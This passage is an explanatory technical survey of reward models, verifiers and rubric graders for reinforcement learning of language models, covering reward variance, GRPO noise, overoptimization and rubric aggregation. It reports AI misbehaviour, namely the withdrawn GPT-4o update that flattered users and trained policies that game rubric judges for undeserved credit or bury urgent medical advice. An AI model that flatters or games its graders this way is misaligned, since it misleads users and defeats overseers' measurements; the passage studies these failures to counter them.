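These were small models, and laboratories have changed their methods since. But the problem reappeared in a much larger product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept this behaviour in check. The update had done well in trials with a small share of users, as one would expect if the trials and the reward both measured what users liked.

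### Research proposals that experts have to judge

Raters can check a program or a passage given more time, but a research proposal is harder to judge because the evidence that would show its value doesn't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well experts agree about such proposals and how well language models predict the experts' choices.

A language model wrote 135 AI safety research proposals based on 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that researcher's discussion.

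The first round of preferences matched 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement across all judgments was 49%. It rose to 68% only among revised judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Keeping only pairs with a score gap of at least two points raised it further. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels on 77% of them.

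This filtering makes each label much more informative by the measure used for binary rewards. If both proposals are equally likely to be the preferred one, a label that matches another expert's view 77% of the time carries about 0.22 bits about that view. At 53% agreement it carries about 0.003 bits, so one filtered label carries about as much information as 85 raw ones. But the filter also removes close comparisons. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would learn from proposals that differ a lot, while policy training would mostly require it to rank similar proposals from the same policy.

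Collecting more labels resolves only some kinds of disagreement. Baig and colleagues classified the causes from transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in another 9% someone didn't know of relevant earlier work. More care or more raters would reduce these errors. In 23%, the researchers expected different results from the experiment, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Averaging those views gives the opinion of this group, and a different group might have the opposite opinion.

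The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, two standard errors are about 10 points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. No other model did better than chance. A verdict that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits of information, roughly an eighth of what a human label carries.

The model judges failed partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

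A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor the models had a fair chance. The experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might well raise the 77% by reducing misreadings, but it would do less about differences in values.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. In *AI #195*, a newsletter from November 2026, Zvi reports that once a shortcut is removed, scores have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models, which have dropped below chance. A model with no relevant ability should score about 50%, so a score reliably below that means the model consistently disagrees with the experts. Zvi suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research, which would matter on questions where the answers are partly opinion. Nobody carried out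 the proposals, so the labels don't show which side is right.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores models on experimental results instead of opinions. The problem is fixed, and a model designs a series of experiments that a separate coding agent carries out. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the TASTE result, since designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing which problem is worth studying. But it does show that research ability can look quite different when it is scored by results.

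Using results like these as a reward takes a lot of compute. Each attempt in TasteVal may use up to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At that rate, grading the 5.3 million rollouts that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would take about 200 million chip-hours. A reward model can score them with little compute, so developers are tempted to use one even where its scores are unreliable.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

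Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy is an incomplete measure because it depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy gradient used in training also depends on the distances between them.

They measure those distances by the reward variance. For a given prompt, this is the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy:

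reward variance = average of (score − mean score)²

The variance of the reward model's scores equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled at random from the policy. An answer that the policy almost never gives has little effect on the variance, even if its score is extreme.

Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, with true qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A reward model that scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But the variance of its scores is 900 times smaller than that of the true qualities, so without rescaling, the policy updates are about 30 times smaller.

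Razin and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so it is 10 times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. The result holds for both the true reward and the score used in training. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly. The limit on growth is needed because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once training began.

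A second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model scores one good answer much higher than everything else and ranks nearly all other pairs of answers wrongly. The high score is enough to teach the policy that answer, and how long this takes depends on how likely the policy was to give it at the start.

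Similarly, a binary verifier can rank answers inaccurately and still teach a policy quickly, provided that the policy sometimes finds a correct answer. Razin and colleagues' definition of accuracy counts a tie as an error if the two answers differ in quality, so a verifier that gives most answers zero has low accuracy. A third theorem shows that no reward model is best for every policy, because the same reward model's scores can differ widely across one policy's usual answers and barely across another's.

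The theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the second and third also treat each answer's probability as separately adjustable. To see whether the conclusions hold for ordinary models, Razin and colleagues trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. A high-quality reward model called ArmoRM stood in for the true reward. They then trained five other reward models on its preferences. The training pairs came partly from the policy's own answers and partly from a ready-made dataset, in different proportions. A further reward model kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but squeezed its scores together. After they put all the scores on a common scale, the reward models had these properties:

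| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on ready-made answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on ready-made answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These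 correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

High variance in a reward model's scores can also fail to improve the true reward. In another experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. The true reward didn't rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate.

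The table also shows that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy during training. The reward model trained only on ready-made answers was the most accurate of the three trained models on that kind of answer, at 76.2%, but it correctly ranked the policy's own answers, which it has to rank during training, only 58.7% of the time. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

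### What GRPO does to small differences

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation magnifies small gaps, so a pair of scores like 0.70 and 0.71 counts as much as 0 and 1. If a reward model shrinks all the true gaps by the same factor, the division restores them. The language model would then learn as fast from the squeezed scores in the three-answer example as from the true ones.

Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. That is plausible, because real reward models don't shrink every gap between scores equally, and the division can't restore differences hidden by noise in the scores.

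Suppose the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.05. How much of the variation within a group reflects quality depends on how much the answers really differ:

| True spread in quality | Observed spread in scores | Share of the score variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.206 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 4% |

GRPO's division gives the advantages the same typical size in all three cases. Without it, updates in the last case would be about a quarter the size of those in the first, so the noise would do less harm. The problem is likely to get worse during training, because as the policy converges on one way of answering, its answers become similar in quality while the noise stays the same.

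A consistent bias in a reward model doesn't average out over many groups as purely random noise does. If the model slightly favours longer answers and the four answers in a group are equally correct, length determines the whole advantage, however slight the bias. A binary verifier would give those four answers the same score, so they would produce no update.

A developer can leave out the division or skip groups whose scores barely differ. Averaging several scores for each answer also helps, since four independent scores halve the random noise. None of these steps removes a bias that all the scores share.

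### What happens when training goes too far

Optimizing a reward model's score usually improves the answers for a while and then makes them worse. This is called overoptimization, and ordinary measurement error explains only part of it. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. If an answer scores 4 points above average, its expected quality is only 2 points above average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but still rises.

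Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse during training. Pan and colleagues explain that the errors get worse because the reward model learns from a limited set of answers, while training moves the policy toward text that is less and less like them. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and the policy keeps moving toward whatever text the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure the effect systematically for language models, in 2022. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the true standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. They then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the true score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the change in true score under reinforcement learning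 followed

change in true score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1) and has the true score back at its starting level when d is e times as large. In terms of KL divergence, which is d², that is about 7.4 times as far from the starting point as the peak. The reward model's own score kept rising well past the peak.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline in true score. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier, so it didn't improve the true score at any given KL distance.

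Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that how well a KL penalty protects against reward model errors depends on how common very large errors are. If very large errors are rare enough, a policy trained with a weak penalty still achieves high quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its score without limit while staying close to the base model and getting no better. The open reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring about those models but weaker evidence about later ones.

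In Razin and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the true reward levelled off sooner when policies were trained on an imperfect reward model than when they were trained on the true reward itself, and it sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training lasts, while variance matters most at the start. For a short run, the less accurate of two reward models may be the better choice.

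How the developer uses the scores matters too. In best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here, because only the order of the scores affects which answer is picked.

These experiments are limited because they use a large reward model in place of the truth. More data can reduce the differences between that model and a small imitation of it. But the raters in Wen and colleagues' study were themselves mistaken, so a perfect imitation of their judgments would still have rewarded convincing errors. In such a case, people's approval can keep rising without a peak that would show a developer when to stop.

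### Reward models that reason, and direct comparison

An ordinary reward model outputs its score in one pass. A generative reward model first writes an analysis, in which it might check a calculation, and then gives a score or picks the better answer. Several 2025 papers, including RM-R1 and J1, trained such models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct verdicts. This makes better use of the model's knowledge, but a verdict that counts as correct because a human rater chose it can still be wrong.

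*TASTE* gives some idea of how much reasoning helps on questions that have no checkable answer. Fable 5 matched the experts' labels 48% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. When it scored one proposal at a time, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model Baig and colleagues examined improved in both settings. Extra reasoning probably helps more where the judge can verify something, as in mathematics, than where experts disagree about priorities.

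Another option is to drop separate scores and compare the rollouts in a group with one another. Each rollout's reward is then the share of its comparisons that it wins. Suppose a reward model would score four answers 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.95, and a judge making direct comparisons ranks them in the same order:

| Separate score | Advantage from the scores | Share of comparisons won | Advantage from the comparisons |
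|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.67 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.71 | −0.58 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 0.72 | −0.48 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.34 |

Direct comparison limits the damage if the 0.95 is an error, perhaps because the reward model overrates a phrase in the answer. But if the score is accurate, direct comparison undervalues the only outstanding answer and reinforces the third for being very slightly better than two mediocre ones.

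Direct comparison doesn't solve the noise problem either. Unless the judge can declare a tie, every comparison produces a winner and a loser, even when the answers are equally good. In a group of 16 equally good rollouts, a judge that picks at random would produce win rates with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and GRPO would scale these differences up to full-sized advantages.

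Direct comparison also requires more judgments. A group of 16 rollouts has 120 pairs, compared with 16 separate scores, and the judge should see each pair in both orders, because swapping the order of two proposals in *TASTE* changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Comparing every rollout with a single reference answer takes only 16 comparisons, or 32 with both orders, but it doesn't distinguish between answers that all beat the reference or all lose to it. Fable 5 was also only two points more accurate in direct comparison than in separate scoring, a difference well within chance on 92 pairs.

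Language models used as judges also tend to prefer their own output, as Pan and colleagues note. A judge built from the same model as the policy may therefore favour the policy's existing habits.

### Combining a reward model with a verifier

A reward model can distinguish far more levels of quality than a binary verifier, but on most hard tasks its scores match the quality people want less reliably. Suppose a group contains one plainly written correct answer and three polished wrong ones. A reward model that gives higher scores to polished answers scores the correct one 1.0 and the others 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. The correct answer's advantage is then −1.70, whereas with a verifier it would be 1.73.

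If all four answers were wrong, the policy would learn nothing from the verifier, while the reward model would still rank the answers. A richer reward could help most in such cases, but raters are also likely to have had the most trouble judging correctness in them, since a problem the policy gets wrong every time may be hard for raters too. A reward model is more reliable on qualities that raters can judge directly, such as whether an explanation is easy to follow.

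That suggests using the verifier to check correctness and the reward model only to rank the answers that pass. For example, wrong answers could earn 0, and correct ones could earn 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.2 for clear writing. If a group has one correct answer with the full bonus, one correct answer with no bonus and two wrong answers, the advantages are 1.17, 0.81, −0.99 and −0.99, so correctness affects them much more than clarity does, as intended.

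When every answer in the group is correct, though, the rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO scales those differences up to full size even if the maximum bonus is only 0.002. As the policy learns to solve more of its prompts, such groups become more common and the reward model gains influence over training, unless the developer omits the division by the standard deviation or skips these groups.

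## Scoring open-ended answers against written rubrics

A reward model outputs a number without reasons, so if a reply about a child's fever scores badly, the developer can't tell whether the cause was a wrong dose or dull prose. With a rubric, someone lists what a good answer to each prompt should do, and a judge, usually a language model, checks every rollout against the list. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned such lists into a reward for GRPO in *Rubrics as Rewards*, presented at ICLR 2026.

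### From criteria to a reward

Before training, a language model uses each question and a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A non-expert should be able to check each criterion without looking anything up. The rubrics in the finished datasets average 7.5 criteria.

Each criterion's category determines its weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. A pitfall is a common mistake, and an answer earns the credit by avoiding it.

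During training, a judge marks each criterion 1 if the rollout meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted average of the marks:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is its mark. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

Suppose the rubric for the fever question has four criteria and the policy writes four answers:

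| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose of medicine | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains which warning signs need a doctor | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks the child's age | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
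| **GRPO advantage** | | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

A binary reward for complete answers would give B, C and D zero. The rubric scores D below B and C, and would do so even if no answer in the group were complete. But it gives B and C the same score, although C gives the wrong dose and B only leaves things out.

A binary verifier is a rubric with one criterion. If that criterion is "the answer matches the key" and its weight is 1, the formula reduces to r = c, where c is 1 or 0.

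### Adding up marks or giving one score

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the sum. The judge reads the answer and the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives a single score from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. This version needs no numerical weights, and the judge can decide that a wrong dose ruins answer C. It also takes fewer judgments, since a group of 16 rollouts needs 16 scores instead of about 120 separate marks for a rubric of average length.

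An overall score doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria, so a low score is harder to trace to a particular fault. Overall scoring still gave the best results in their experiments. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on rubrics, cites a similar finding by Zhang (2026). On tasks that demand completeness, a judge that used a detailed rubric to give one verdict did better than a judge that checked each item separately, because item-by-item checking can hide what is missing from the answer as a whole.

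### Gains over a plain rating scale

In the main baseline, the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without rubrics on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They report that the best rubric method improved on the plain ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% improvement would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

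The HealthBench gain may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because HealthBench grades answers by rubric and training on rubrics prepares a model for that kind of test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key.

The choice of baseline also matters. When the judge rated each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, the rubric's advantage shrank to a small one. A further experiment separates the two ingredients. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

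| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric adds about eight points on its own, and together they add twelve. A developer with reference answers can therefore get about two-thirds of the full gain without writing a rubric. A model trained directly to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4%.

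Rubrics also made small judges more useful. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of different sizes compare clinician-approved answers with versions that another model had deliberately made worse. The rubric helped every judge pick the better answer, and helped the smaller ones most. When a 7-billion-parameter judge supplied the training reward, the rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, above the 25.3% that GPT-4o-mini achieved without a rubric. But the benefit didn't vary smoothly with judge size, and the gain with a 14-billion-parameter judge was only 0.1 points.

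### Who writes the criteria, and when

Expert rubrics take a lot of work to write. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. In the table above, machine-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' rubrics as a training reward, even though physicians' criteria also determine the test score, which should have favoured the physicians' rubrics.

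That result depended on giving the model that wrote the rubrics a reference answer. Without one, policies trained on rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.9%, and those trained on rubrics from GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored only slightly higher, at 34.2%. Expert knowledge seems to matter more than which model writes the rubric.

Another set of runs tested which parts of the rubric mattered. The full rubric scored 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the lesser criteria were useful. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing pitfalls has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make. Their result is evidence against generic negative criteria, but a criterion aimed at a mistake the policy actually makes could still help.

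One argument for revising rubrics during training is that a criterion every rollout in a group meets adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect once GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Another is that a fixed rubric doesn't penalize new habits that nobody foresaw. Chen and colleagues describe two systems that update their rubrics. OnlineRubrics compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy at each step and writes new criteria from the differences. DR Tulu, which trains research agents, adds both positive and negative criteria during training, and filters them by how much their scores vary to keep the list from growing without limit.

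Revising the rubric makes progress harder to measure. If the criteria get stricter, the average reward can fall even as the answers improve, so the developer also needs a fixed test.

### A small expert budget against a binary reward

Experts can also write one rubric for a whole task. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, researchers at the investment company Vanguard started with expert grades for about 100 rewritten search queries and explanations of what made each query good or bad. They condensed the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35), naming the key people, places and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean one-line query (0.15). A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Before training, the researchers checked that the judge's scores ranked queries as the experts did.

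The final reward blends the rubric score with a graded retrieval score, which is higher when passages containing the known answer appear near the top of the search results. The table shows how often such a passage appeared in the top three. It also shows the share of groups whose rewards differed, measured before training:

| Training reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in the top three |
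|---|---|---|
| None, original question used unchanged | – | 71.9% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval score and rubric | 43.9% to 44.6% | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The researchers' main result is that the best blend scored six points higher than the binary reward. But the binary run ended four points below leaving the question alone, so most of that gap comes from avoiding the binary reward's harm. The runs with graded rewards also used dynamic sampling, which resamples groups whose rewards are all equal. The binary run did not, and it might have done better if it had.

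Comparing the last two rows is fairer. The graded retrieval score supplied gradients for six times as many groups as the binary reward, yet the trained model only matched the original questions. Adding the rubric hardly changed the number of useful groups but raised the result by about two points at each of the three blending weights tested. So the rubric helped by improving the direction of the updates.

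The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the exact retrieval target. Without it, a model trained to get the answer into the top ten, then tested on the top three, did three points worse than one trained for the top three, but the rubric reduced that gap to at most 0.4 points.

These were single runs on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions with known answers. They don't show how well the method works in finance, the field the researchers have in mind, or on tasks with no answer key to provide the retrieval score.

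### What a weighted sum assumes

Adding up marks lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another at a fixed rate. This is reasonable for style and detail, but it fails when one error makes the rest of the answer worthless.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics shows how this can happen. It is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, whose category weights add up to 5.3.

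Suppose one answer recommends 500 units, more than three times the reference dose, but applies the formula, shows each step, uses the patient's data, interprets the test results, explains why the first dose should be partial, and warns about overcorrection. It fails only the essential criterion about the dose, so its reward is 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or 0.81. A brief answer recommends 150 units and explains that a full correction would be risky. It meets the dose, justification and pitfall criteria, for a reward of 2.6 ÷ 5.3, or 0.49. Training would push the policy toward the first answer.

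A larger weight on the dose would fix this example. But to guarantee that the other criteria can never outweigh the dose, its weight would have to exceed the sum of theirs, and two criteria in the same rubric can't both meet that condition.

Adding up the scores also assumes that quality consists of the listed parts, so anything the rubric omits, including padding and unnecessary tests, doesn't affect the total. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that any fixed, finite set of criteria fails to capture some possible standard of quality. The parts can also interact. Advice to call an ambulance is worth much less if it appears on the second page, but a criterion that checks only for its presence gives full credit.

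*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a case in which a policy trained on summed criteria does not tell the user to call emergency services until 2,165 characters into its answer. The researchers also edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts to see how the changes affected the reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

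They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model and changed only how the reward combined the criteria. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, which played no part in training:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
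| Same criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A failure clause specifies an error, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group's credit. Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the reward by 5.8 points with these clauses but did not lower the reward under the weighted sum. Removing the clauses reduced appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

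Changing the aggregation recovered up to 11 of the 28 points lost, so summing credit caused part of the loss. Most of the loss remained because credit still adds up across groups, so extra material still raises the score. Training the model to imitate answers from the same rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, so the prompts and subject matter didn't cause the loss.

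The effect of the weighted sum also depended on the field. In writing, it raised appropriateness by 16 points. In science, it lowered appropriateness. Regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points there, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

Some judges output a degree of confidence for each criterion instead of a yes or no. The weights then don't fully determine how much each criterion counts. Suppose a judge's average score for "lists the warning signs" is 0.95 when an answer lists them and 0.05 when it doesn't, while for "has a reassuring tone" the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, meeting the first criterion raises the average reward 4.5 times as much as meeting the second.

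Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tried to fix the imbalance by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gap. Even though they used the true labels to rescale, the share of groups that a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's noise on the criteria that are hardest for it to assess, much as GRPO's division magnifies noise in a reward model's scores.

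Counting yes-or-no verdicts did far worse, ranking 31.4% of groups correctly, and Fan and colleagues note that it produces many ties. Their own method keeps the continuous scores but limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers. It ranked answers better than the alternatives they compared it with.

### Letting essential criteria cap the score

A gate stops other criteria from making up for an essential failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Other answers keep their weighted sum. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, breaking a non-negotiable rule gives a penalty score only to the corresponding dimension, such as tool use, and the other dimensions still count.

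Gates bring back the problem of missing gradients, because an answer rarely meets many criteria at once. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, putting all the criteria into a single all-or-nothing group left about two-thirds of the groups of sampled answers with identical rewards. Appropriateness was as high as with several criteria groups, but coverage was lower, at 33.5.

Grouping also changes how often meeting a criterion is rewarded. In a group of four, if the policy independently meets each of the other three criteria half the time, meeting the fourth gets the group's credit only one time in eight. If it meets each of the others 95% of the time, meeting the fourth gets the credit 86% of the time. The reward therefore favours completing a nearly finished group over meeting scattered criteria, as intended, but it gives a weak policy little signal to learn from.

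A judge's mistakes also do more harm when an answer must meet every essential criterion to pass. If a judge recognizes each met criterion 95% of the time, it wrongly rejects 14% of answers that meet all three essential criteria. At 80%, it wrongly rejects 49%.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, soften the gate. They build a graph of which criteria depend on which, so that credit for using evidence, for example, depends on the facts being right. For a criterion with one prerequisite,

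adjusted credit = credit × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only in certain situations.

Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for use of evidence, and the prerequisite is strong. As q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the adjusted credit rises from 0.47 to 0.61. With a hard gate at 0.5, the credit would jump from 0 to 0.9, so a small error in judging the facts could determine whether the answer gets any credit for its use of evidence.

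On 500 HealthBench conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 after training on the plain sum, 54.6 with hard gates and 62.9 with soft ones. The order was the same on writing and legal tasks and with a second model, averaged over three runs each. The low scores for hard gates seem to conflict with the success of all-or-nothing groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The results may differ because that paper's judge gave one verdict on each group of criteria as a whole, so errors in separate marks could not multiply.

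### Adding rubrics to tasks with an answer key

A task with a checkable answer can also have a rubric. Yu and colleagues work on questions about images, where a program can verify the final answer but not everything that led to it. Their rubrics add criteria for what the model should have seen in the image and for its intermediate steps.

The method checks criteria with a program where possible. If a criterion concerns a number, a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the grading model's training data. A judge scores each remaining criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither the extracting model nor the judge sees the image, because a model that saw it might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

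They tested these precautions on responses designed to earn undeserved credit. The standard setup wrongly marked criteria as met in 18.0% of cases. The rate rose to 21.2% without the checking program and to 22.4% when the grading model could see the correct values and the image.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5:

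| Training data | Answer check only | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The answer check alone produced most of the improvement, roughly three or four points, and the rubric added another 0.8 to 1.7. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the rubric method changed the criteria, how they were checked and how their scores were scaled all at once.

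Chen and colleagues describe related uses in reasoning tasks. Yuan and colleagues (2026) use rubrics to penalize faulty steps in mathematical solutions that happen to reach the right answer. LongTraceRL, which trains models to reason over long texts, gives rubric credit only when the final answer is correct, so a wrong answer gets no credit for mentioning the right facts. Among correct answers, the rubric can distinguish sound solutions from lucky ones.

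## How trained models exploit rubric graders

A rubric score can rise without the answers getting better. The judge may credit a criterion that an answer doesn't meet, or an answer may meet every criterion and still be poor because the rubric leaves something out. A better judge can correct the first problem but not the second. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately.

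### One judge for training, three for checking

The researchers at Scale AI, a data company, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the trained model's answers to 300 other prompts. The panel's scores were not used in training. The panel and the training judge applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between their scores came from the judging.

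The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

A credit is new if the training judge gives it at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. If a policy gains 20 equally weighted credits and all three panel models reject eight of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as rejected if even one panel model approves it.

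| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies did no better. With the weak judge and medical prompts, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The share of credits that are wrong can rise because there are more wrong credits or fewer genuine ones. For example, eight wrong credits are 40% of a total of 20, but 67% if fewer genuine credits bring the total down to 12. Under the weak judge, the panel's score levelled off while the judge's kept rising, so genuine gains were running out. By the end, most of the new credits were for things that no panel model could find in the answers.

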